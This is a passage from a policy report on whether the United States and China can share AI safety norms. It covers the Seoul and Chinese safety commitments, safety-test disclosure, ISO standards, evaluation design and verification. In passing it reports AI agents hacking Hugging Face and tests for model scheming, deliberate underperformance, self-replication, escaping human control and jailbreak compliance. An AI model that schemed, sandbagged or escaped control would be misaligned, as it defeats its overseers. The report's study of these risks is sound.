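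The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not appear to apply to chips that stay in the United States. A joint test could run in an American data centre, but a Chinese developer would have to send its model there or run it on American servers by remote access. Either could require a Chinese licence if the model is unpublished. The developer would also risk the American government obtaining its data.

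Company policies can block a model test before either government does. OpenAI cut off API access for developers in China in 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control from its services in 2025. An American developer with such a policy would have to make an exception before a Chinese laboratory could test its model.

A less ambitious arrangement would avoid most of these obstacles. Each country's developers could give access only to a domestic tester, and the two testers could use the same published method and publish their scores. No weights, transcripts or unpublished models would cross a border, and neither government would need to license the exchange. The method would spread, but each side would still have to trust a tester under the other government's authority. The testers could check the method's reliability by running it on the same open models and comparing results.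 Neither side could check in this way whether the other had honestly tested its unpublished models.

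## The Seoul safety commitments and their Chinese counterpart

Export controls restrict the exchange of technology, but they don't stop companies from publishing promises about their own conduct, as AI developers in both the United States and China have done. Twenty companies, three of them Chinese, have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a similar domestic text that December. By the end of 2025, most of the American signers had published the safety framework that the Seoul text requires, and none of the Chinese signers had. Several of the American companies then weakened theirs.

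### What the companies promised in Seoul

The first 16 companies to sign the Seoul commitments included nine from the United States, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but only one from China, Zhipu AI. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, along with Nvidia and Magic from the United States. The commitments, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policies as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required every signer to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. That summit opened three days after MLex's report, so the newcomers had almost no time to write one.

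A company that signs the commitments promises to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It will also describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

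This last promise is a collaboration problem, but the text provides for no inspector and no penalty. Each company chooses its own thresholds, much as a factory certified to ISO 14001 chooses its own pollution targets. A company may also change its approach if it publicly explains why.

The definition of frontier AI leaves another gap, because it covers only general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A developer whose models trail the best American ones by several months could argue that it has no frontier models to assess.

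The Seoul text gives home governments a role that suits rival states. Companies should take advice on thresholds from their home governments, as appropriate, and may give them details that are too sensitive to publish. Chinese and American companies therefore don't have to give confidential information to each other's governments, which probably made the text easier to sign. But beyond what the companies publish, each side has to rely on the other's government to know whether that country's companies are keeping their commitments.

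### The Chinese alliance's commitments

China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members include most of the country's large technology firms, issued its own commitments in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 first signers, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, so every Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments has signed the AIIA's too. Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, which were all on the US Entity List by then, signed only the AIIA commitments.

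| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general, with extra attention to large ones |
| Testing | Severe risks, before release and sometimes during training | Attack by expert testers before each release or update; reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Company sets levels of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | Company sets "realistic" risk baselines |
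| Stopping | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | No provision |
| Disclosure | A published framework and reports on how the company carries it out, except for sensitive details | Safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and potential risks |
| Open-source models | No specific provision | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights | Data encryption, access controls, regular penetration tests and plans for responding to incidents |

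The Chinese text is stricter in a few places. It requires new tests when a company updates a model, which the Seoul text does not clearly do. It also mentions open-source releases, which matter because a developer can't recall model weights once people have downloaded them. But it doesn't define "appropriate" measures for these releases, so a company could satisfy the clause with a warning in the documentation.

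The main thing missing from the Chinese commitments is a promise to hold back a model that fails the signer's risk baseline. Signers must set a baseline, but they don't have to publish or explain it. Most of the other commitments serve the signers' own interests. A hospital is more likely to buy a model that has passed reliability tests, and encryption protects the developer's trade secrets as well as its users.

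A revised version of the alliance's text appeared in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this network of research institutions China's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings.

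The 2025 revision also dropped the companies' 2024 promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Misuse is the only frontier risk the new version specifies, so a company could comply without assessing whether its own system might escape human control.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) pointed out in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader commented on the article that companies had not signed the revision yet because it was a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had just reported how they had carried out the original commitments. The revised text is written on behalf of CnAISDA's members and lists no companies, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that it had withdrawn.

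### Did the Chinese text come from Seoul?

The Chinese commitments appeared seven months after the Seoul ones. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that Seoul directly inspired them, citing similar promises and sometimes identical language. The shared promises on testing are weak evidence of this, because any safety pledge would probably mention testing. Less predictable similarities are better evidence. Both texts include commitments to state a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and to build AI that helps with society's most serious problems. Translation into English would not have added the promise about society's problems, though it can make the wording of two texts look more alike than it is.

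The drafters could also have seen the Seoul text, since it was public and Zhipu had signed it. Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

Industry pledges were already an established practice in China. The AIIA had published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in May 2019, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Chinese institutions were also testing for some unusual risks before the summit. In April 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, released a safety benchmark that covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity in models. According to the newsletter ChinAI, later updates were narrower, and the one for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact.

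The alliance most likely put some of the content of the Seoul commitments into a form that Chinese companies already knew. If so, its drafters read the clauses on thresholds and stopping and chose to leave them out. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy. The less demanding parts of the norm would then have spread from one rival to the other within months, while the most demanding part was left out of this text.

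Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, is a possible intermediary. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that it briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco in October 2026 and has hosted discussions that included Google DeepMind. One of Concordia's leaders said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. The briefing came almost two years after the alliance's commitments, so it is not evidence that Concordia helped to shape them.

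The Chinese state had a more direct influence. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the AIIA, and CAICT belongs to the ministry. CAICT's president is also the alliance's secretary-general, and CAICT leads the initiative, according to the revised commitments. Singer says the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company may therefore sign to please its regulator or to influence the next law. The ministry could make the company's promise binding, but the promise could also lose force if the ministry's priorities change.

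Companies made both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, but governments organised them. The British and South Korean ministries involved in the Seoul text had no authority over most of the companies that signed it.

### Which signers published a framework

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had published safety frameworks as of December 2025. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments.

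| Headquarters | Signers | Published a framework | Did not publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 3 | Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

The Chinese result is poor, but three companies are a small sample. If publishing had nothing to do with nationality, the chance that all three would be among the eight non-publishers would be about one in 20. Among only the nine signers from outside the United States, it would be about one in four. The figures are better evidence that American companies published than that Chinese companies were unusually reluctant.

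Two accounts of the record of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, contradict each other. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, marked Zhipu's framework in an indicator as published, with "implementation in progress".

The indicator is probably wrong. Its wording matches an answer that companies could choose in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), so it most likely repeats what Zhipu said about itself. METR did not count Zhipu among the companies that had published a framework by that December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, stated that the company "has no published framework". Zhipu may have had internal rules in mind when it answered the survey, but the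 Seoul commitments require a public document.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released frameworks before the Seoul summit, so not every company that published one was responding to it. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which suggests that the Seoul promise had some effect. The law has since become another reason to publish. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

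### How American developers weakened their promises

Some companies that published their safety frameworks on time have still retreated from the most demanding part of the Seoul text. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a dangerous threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. The institute singles out the third version of Anthropic's framework and urges the company to reverse the change.

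It is debatable whether this breaks the Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop or deploy a model with unacceptable risks makes no exception for a company whose rivals do so. But the text allows approaches to "evolve", so a company can argue that it complied by announcing the change.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since said developers should be able to slow or pause work on frontier models, and that the head of Google DeepMind would also back a pause. All three set the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. None has offered to pause first, as expected in a collaboration problem. The proposals do not specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

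The frameworks have other weaknesses, according to the institute. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure that connects a breached threshold to the decision to release a model.

A panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the institute. For safety frameworks, the panel gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D. Zhipu and Alibaba, which had published no frameworks, received a D−, only slightly below xAI. France's Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek, which has signed only the Chinese text, both received an F. The grades are expert opinions, and the institute has campaigned for some of the policies it favours, but the results suggest that a published framework can be worth very little.

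### Safety results for Chinese models

A developer that has published a framework still has to run the tests to implement it. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, examined what nine leading Chinese developers had disclosed about 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, gives the main figures.

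| Disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result that researchers could match to a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Matched result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine matched results available by launch are among the 31. The 13 releases in neither the 31 nor the 813 presumably came with some safety information but no result for the particular model released.

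These figures probably make the companies look worse than they are. The count starts more than three years before either set of commitments, and it gives a small variant of an old model the same weight as a new flagship. A company that published full results for one flagship and none for nine smaller versions would score 10 percent. But these problems can explain only part of the gap. Even if only a tenth of the 857 releases were important enough to need a published test, the 31 matched results would cover just over a third of them, and the nine results available by launch would cover about a tenth.

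The companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. The Chinese commitments call for testing every model before release but not for publishing the scores, so the count measures disclosure more than compliance. Two of the nine companies, Moonshot and StepFun, were not among the first signers of either text.

The reported figures cover only Chinese developers, so they can't show how much better Western ones are. The nearest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's grade for risk assessment, which covers both internal and external testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, while Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek received an F. The French developer Mistral also received an F, so weak testing is not confined to China.

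Chinese companies began to disclose more in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its flagship model closed, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model.

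The commitments are unlikely to be the main cause of this change, which came almost two years after companies signed the Chinese text. Moonshot was not one of those companies. Thorbecke attributes the change to debate abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials had announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. In September the government had also added the risk of loss of control to its AI safety guidance, although the revised industry text no longer mentioned that risk.

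CAICT may make testing more regular. ChinAI reported that in 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register their models for safety assessments, and that it would then issue certificates and publicise the results. These assessments would add a form of verification that the Seoul commitments lack. But CAICT promotes the industry's pledge and belongs to the ministry that supports the industry, so foreign developers may not regard it as independent.

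### The Shanghai AI Lab framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework adopts the part of the Seoul approach that the alliance left out. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published it in July 2025, the same month as the revised commitments. The lab is state-backed, develops its own models and belongs to CnAISDA.

The framework sets two thresholds for each type of risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk the developer should not accept. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, it should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. Past the red line, it should suspend development or deployment.

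Researchers at the lab then tested about 20 Chinese and Western models against these thresholds. The tests covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulating people. According to AI45Lab, the project behind the tests, they also covered dangers from the model itself, including scheming (such as lying under pressure or deliberately doing badly on a test), self-replication, AI research outside human control, and collusion between AI agents to commit fraud. The researchers found no model past a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. They could not rule out that most had also reached the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

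Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observed in his newsletter, Import AI, that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories. Elmgren and colleagues note that the lab ran its evaluations on Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The evidence for diffusion is much stronger here than for the alliance's commitments, because the Chinese researchers used a foreign institute's tools and partnered with Concordia, which works with both sides.

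Shanghai AI Lab has since issued an update called F1.5. As of June 2026, the large commercial developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu had not yet published safety frameworks, so none of them had publicly adopted the lab's thresholds. The lab's red lines cannot stop a release by DeepSeek unless DeepSeek or the government chooses to apply them. The lab can test other companies' open models after release, but by then it is too late to withhold the weights.

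### Zhipu before and after its listing

Zhipu's case is the best available test of whether export controls end a Chinese company's voluntary participation in safety work. The company signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and the Chinese ones in December. The US government put it on the Entity List in January 2025, and a few weeks later Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework.

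The timing of the listing is only weak evidence that it discouraged Zhipu from publishing a framework. MiniMax and 01.AI missed the same deadline, and neither appears among the AI companies that Washington had listed. Zhipu had also published no framework in the eight months before it was listed. The listing did not deter other Chinese companies from signing either, since MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul group the following month.

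Zhipu kept taking part in international safety efforts. In October 2025 its chief executive signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In 2026 Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the institute's index to answer its survey. The institute found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful preparation for incidents. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that the dangers of self-improving AI will require international cooperation.

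Listing therefore does not automatically end voluntary participation. But Zhipu's activities since 2025 were inexpensive, and none required an American company to send it controlled technology. Taking part in a foreign survey or public statement can also improve a listed company's reputation with overseas customers. The case provides little evidence about whether Zhipu would join a scheme that required it to share test methods, admit inspectors or delay a model.

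The need for such a scheme has grown as Zhipu's models have improved. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though the best closed American models were well ahead. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came much closer to them. When Anthropic tested several models on 100 tasks that involved attacking compiled software, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 percent of trials, compared with 6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

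Zhipu carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and released its weights in stages, according to Thorbecke. The Chinese commitments do not clearly require this much caution. But without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell what test result, if any, would have led Zhipu to keep the weights private.

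## Shared tests and formal standards for AI

Outsiders can learn little from a safety threshold unless they know how the developer tests for it. American and Chinese developers would need a common testing method before they could compare results. The United States and China both belong to an international committee that writes standards for AI, but it has worked mainly on vocabulary, data and management. Developers and governments still use their own methods to test for dangerous capabilities.

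### The joint committee on AI

ISO and IEC develop AI standards through SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. In September 2025, SC 42 had 49 national bodies as full participants and another 26 as observers, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). More than 800 experts worked on its projects. It had published 40 standards and was developing 61 more.

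A standard usually takes about three years from the approval of the project to publication, although ISO also has schedules of 18 and 24 months. The main stages are:

1. Proposal. The participating national bodies vote on whether to start the project. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five must offer experts.
2. Drafting. A working group of experts writes the text.
3. Committee draft. National bodies send comments, and the group revises the text until it has consensus.
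4. Enquiry. National bodies vote on a near-final draft, which needs the two-thirds majority that China's WAPI failed to win.
5. Approval and publication. The national bodies vote again if the enquiry led to technical changes.

Thirty-five countries voted at the enquiry stage on SC 42's standard for AI terminology, according to ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022).

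Americans hold the main administrative posts in SC 42. ANSI, the US national body, runs the secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027. An American also leads the working group on data. China leads the group on computational approaches, whose work includes how to measure a model's performance and efficiency. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018.

China prepares its positions in a national committee that mirrors SC 42. In July 2025 this committee had 602 member companies and 106 experts registered with SC 42, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). Those experts were about an eighth of SC 42's total. *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (王 and 曹, 2026) reported that China had 155 registrations by November 2026, but this figure may count people twice if they belong to two working groups. A large delegation can write more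 of a draft, but it still has only one vote on the result.

SC 42's published standards cover subjects such as data quality, bias, explainability and the effects of AI systems on people. One from 2024, on keeping automated systems controllable, comes closer to addressing severe risks. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) reports that a working group was also discussing a document on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. By 2025 SC 42 had added a series on testing AI systems and work on reporting AI incidents. None of its published standards sets a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or can break into computer networks on its own.

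### China's 78 standards

In November 2026, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) breaks down the total.

| Type | Number | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 29 | Data governance, human-computer interaction, security and trustworthiness |
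| For particular industries | 49 | Smart cities, manufacturing, logistics, water management |

The total includes unfinished work. One of the regulator's examples, a smart-city standard with experts from 16 countries, had only recently become a formal project. The first part of another, on using AI to predict when industrial equipment will need maintenance, had been published. By July 2025, the Chinese committee's group for basic and international standards had led work on six published international standards.

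The regulator did not say how many of the 78 concern severe risks. The 49 industry standards probably do not, which would leave at most 29, and the subjects it named suggest that the number is small. The closest example is a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which the regulator called the world's first proposed international standard for governing it. The guideline covers deepfakes and "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a model, often through its training data. Both are real dangers, but a standard for dealing with them does not test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

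The guideline also shows how slowly a committee can move. It was already an approved SC 42 project in July 2025, but 16 months later the regulator still called it a proposal, even though it is a technical specification, which normally needs fewer rounds of voting than a full standard.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. China has adopted it as a national standard, according to SESEC. Anthropic announced a certificate in January 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft have certificates for some of their AI services. In China, Alibaba's cloud business holds one. The norm has therefore passed the participation and adoption steps on both sides.

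An auditor first reviews the company's documents. These must state which activities the certificate will cover, who is responsible for them, how the company assesses risks and how its systems might affect people. The company must also consider 38 listed controls, on matters such as data, record-keeping and suppliers, and justify any it leaves out. The auditor then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own procedures, including internal audits and reviews by senior managers. Since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what certifiers must know and do.

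As with ISO 14001, the company sets its own targets, including what test result should stop a release. Suppose a company decides that a model may give limited help with pathogens if a vice-president approves. The auditor can check that the vice-president signed the form, but cannot fail the company under the standard for allowing too much help. A certificate may also cover a cloud service but not the laboratory that trains the model.

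### What two laboratories must agree on

A useful evaluation standard would have to settle much more than the questions. The table uses a hacking test as its example.

| Element | What the laboratories must fix |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Who the attacker is, what help they have and what harm they could do, such as a novice attacking a hospital's network |
| Tasks | Which systems the model must break into, and how closely they resemble real ones |
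| Tools and time | Whether the model can run code or search the web, and how long it may work |
| Elicitation effort | How hard the testers try to get the best performance, for instance through better prompts, extra training or repeated attempts |
| Scoring | Whether partial success counts, and who or what grades the work |
| Threshold | The score at which the developer must act |

Elicitation effort is easy to overlook and can reverse a result. Suppose two laboratories test the same model on the same 100 tasks, and both treat it as dangerous if it solves at least half. The model has a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt at any task. Laboratory A allows one attempt per task, so it expects the model to solve 10 tasks and pass the safety test easily.

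Laboratory B allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Laboratory B therefore expects the model to solve 65 tasks, and so to fail the test. The model would pass with six attempts, which give an expected score of 47, but fail with seven, which give 52. If better software raised the chance of success on each attempt to 20 percent, four attempts would be enough for the model to fail.

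Which laboratory is right depends on the threat model. A hacker can tell when an attempt to get into a network has worked, so allowing ten attempts is realistic, and a real attacker might make thousands. A novice with ten recipes for a toxin, nine of them faulty, may have no safe way to tell which one works, so Laboratory B's scoring would exaggerate the danger in that case.

Laboratory A cannot simply convert its score to match B's, because its average of 10 percent could also come from a model that has a 20 percent chance of solving each of half the tasks and no chance of solving the rest. With ten attempts at each task, that model would be expected to solve 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45 percent, of the tasks, and more attempts would never raise its expected score above 50 percent. A standard should therefore require both laboratories either to use the same effort or to report separate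 results for each task at several levels of effort.

### Existing shared tests

MLCommons, a US-based industry consortium, has the most developed shared test of how chatbots respond to harmful requests. The consortium grew out of a benchmark for the speed of AI hardware, and Alibaba had a seat on its founding board in 2020 alongside Google, Intel and Nvidia. As a partner organisation of SC 42, MLCommons can contribute to the committee's drafts but not vote on them.

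MLCommons released its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It covers 12 types of harm, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts and kept half of them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. Software grades the answers and compares each system's rate of unacceptable answers with that of reference models. A system with less than half the reference rate gets "very good", and one with more than three times that rate gets "poor". In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models got "very good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o got "good". No system earned the top grade, which requires fewer than one unacceptable answer in 1,000.

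AILuminate uses the same prompts, grader and grading scale for every system, so the results are comparable. It measures whether a chatbot refuses or avoids harmful requests, but not how much damage the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. That potential for damage matters more for the thresholds in frontier safety frameworks.

Government institutes have tried to agree on methods through an international network that the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

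For their first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts about a document. They found that small differences in method could affect the scores. In 2025 a second exercise, led by Singapore, tested two open models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the software that graded the answers made enough mistakes to need human checks. A third exercise examined AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The institutes learned a good deal about testing in Mandarin, but no institute from mainland China took part.

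China's counterpart, CnAISDA, is not a single laboratory with legal powers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight parts of the Chinese state with an interest in AI risk and concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". Even if the international network invited China, it might be unclear who should attend. Chinese researchers already share some methods with the network's members, since Shanghai AI Lab uses British software to run its tests.

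The Chinese standards committee is also drafting a national standard for evaluating the alignment of language models, meaning how well their behaviour matches human intentions. SESEC reports that the committee wants other countries to adopt Chinese AI benchmarks, including ones for artificial general intelligence. The two countries could therefore bring competing methods to SC 42, as they did with Wi-Fi security.

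For now, the American government tests Chinese models without Chinese help. In September 2025 its testing centre, CAISI, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need cooperation from DeepSeek, which could not see the tests. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work.

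These large differences probably reflect a real weakness in DeepSeek's safeguards. But the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, presented the evaluation as proof of American superiority and a warning against relying on foreign AI. A Chinese developer could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have publicised a result favourable to DeepSeek as widely.

### OpenAI's proposal and the talks of September 2026

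OpenAI has proposed building common standards around CAISI. In May 2026 an OpenAI executive supported a US-led global body that could include China, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. OpenAI published a fuller proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September, two days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council.

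OpenAI wants AI safety institutes around the world to set standards together through CAISI, Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*. The institutes would agree on how to classify incidents and how to track, report and respond to alignment problems. The standards would cover incidents both in testing and in the real world. OpenAI also wants standards for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, according to *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026).

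Agreeing on classes of incident would be easier than getting developers to admit to incidents. Those that happen during testing are especially easy to hide, because the company may be the only one that knows about them.

The choice of CAISI to coordinate the standards is harder for China to accept than their content, because CAISI also publishes critical evaluations of Chinese developers' models. Beijing also launched a rival organisation in July 2026, with 29 member countries and no major Western democracy, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China already has a vote in SC 42, which had begun work on incident reporting by 2025. However, OpenAI's route would probably be faster, and government institutes can discuss some matters that a committee of 49 countries cannot.

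The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI incidents directly. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent did not explain how the system would work and that the next meeting might take place in about two months. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI under the new arrangement. On the same day, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

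Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that a notification system would not require the two sides to trust each other first. It would need named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. It would mainly help prevent misunderstandings, for example if an AI agent attacked a foreign network without its developer's knowledge and the victim's government suspected a deliberate attack. Such an attack is plausible, since about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

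A hotline works only if someone answers it, and in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also pointed out that the proposal did not involve private companies. This is a serious omission because a developer will usually learn of an incident before its government does. A notification system between governments would need either a domestic rule requiring companies to report quickly or a private body that passes reports on.

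Earlier talks failed partly because the wrong people attended. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts to a 2024 meeting in Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted to loosen export controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts, and a modest exchange of good practice instead of a negotiated deal. The American think tank IFP wants the dialogue to go further by producing joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and preparing ways to verify them.

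### Claims that could be checked without exposing secrets

In November 2026, a group of American, Chinese and European researchers proposed turning broad goals into specific claims that an outsider can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight, of which auditors and inspectors are the familiar form; proof, which can come from cryptography; and infrastructure, which includes the chips and data centres that run the models. They say these methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

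Applied to the norms discussed here, this approach suggests that some claims are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | Possible check | What can stay secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| This open model gets this score | Another laboratory repeats the test | Training data and methods | The model may have seen the questions in training |
| The model on sale is the one the tester examined | Comparison of cryptographic fingerprints | Weights | Shows that the model is the same, not that the test was good |
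| This data centre has not trained a model above an agreed size | Chip records, with power and network monitors | Weights, data and most of the training method | Training could take place somewhere else |
| The company has reported every serious incident | Tamper-evident records, auditors and whistleblowers | Customers' data | Nobody can be sure that the records are complete |

A cryptographic fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a model's weights. Any change to the weights produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. A tester could record the fingerprint on the day of the test. The developer would later have to use secure hardware or a mathematical proof to show that the model serving its customers had the same fingerprint. This would stop a company from submitting a harmless version for testing and selling another. The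 model would also need a new check after every update.

Chinese and Western writers have both suggested ways to check claims about AI without exposing a model's weights or data. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University centre, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing either. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims and keep weights, training data and test questions out of the inspection. This agreement among researchers suggests that the technical ideas are not unique to one side, though it does not commit either government.

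*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It also finds that a party can show what it did far more easily than it can prove what it did not do, which is the difficulty in the last two rows of the table.

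*When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection. American and Chinese AI companies may similarly agree first on claims that are easy to check, even if those aren't the most important ones. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has released the model but not whether it is using it internally.

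Private bodies could carry out some of these checks, such as repeating tests on open models or keeping a register of fingerprints, but they would need the host government's permission to enter a foreign data centre. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that companies' own reports cannot replace outside oversight. This also applies to a consortium that only collects its members' reports.

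### Slow standards, dangerous details and distrust

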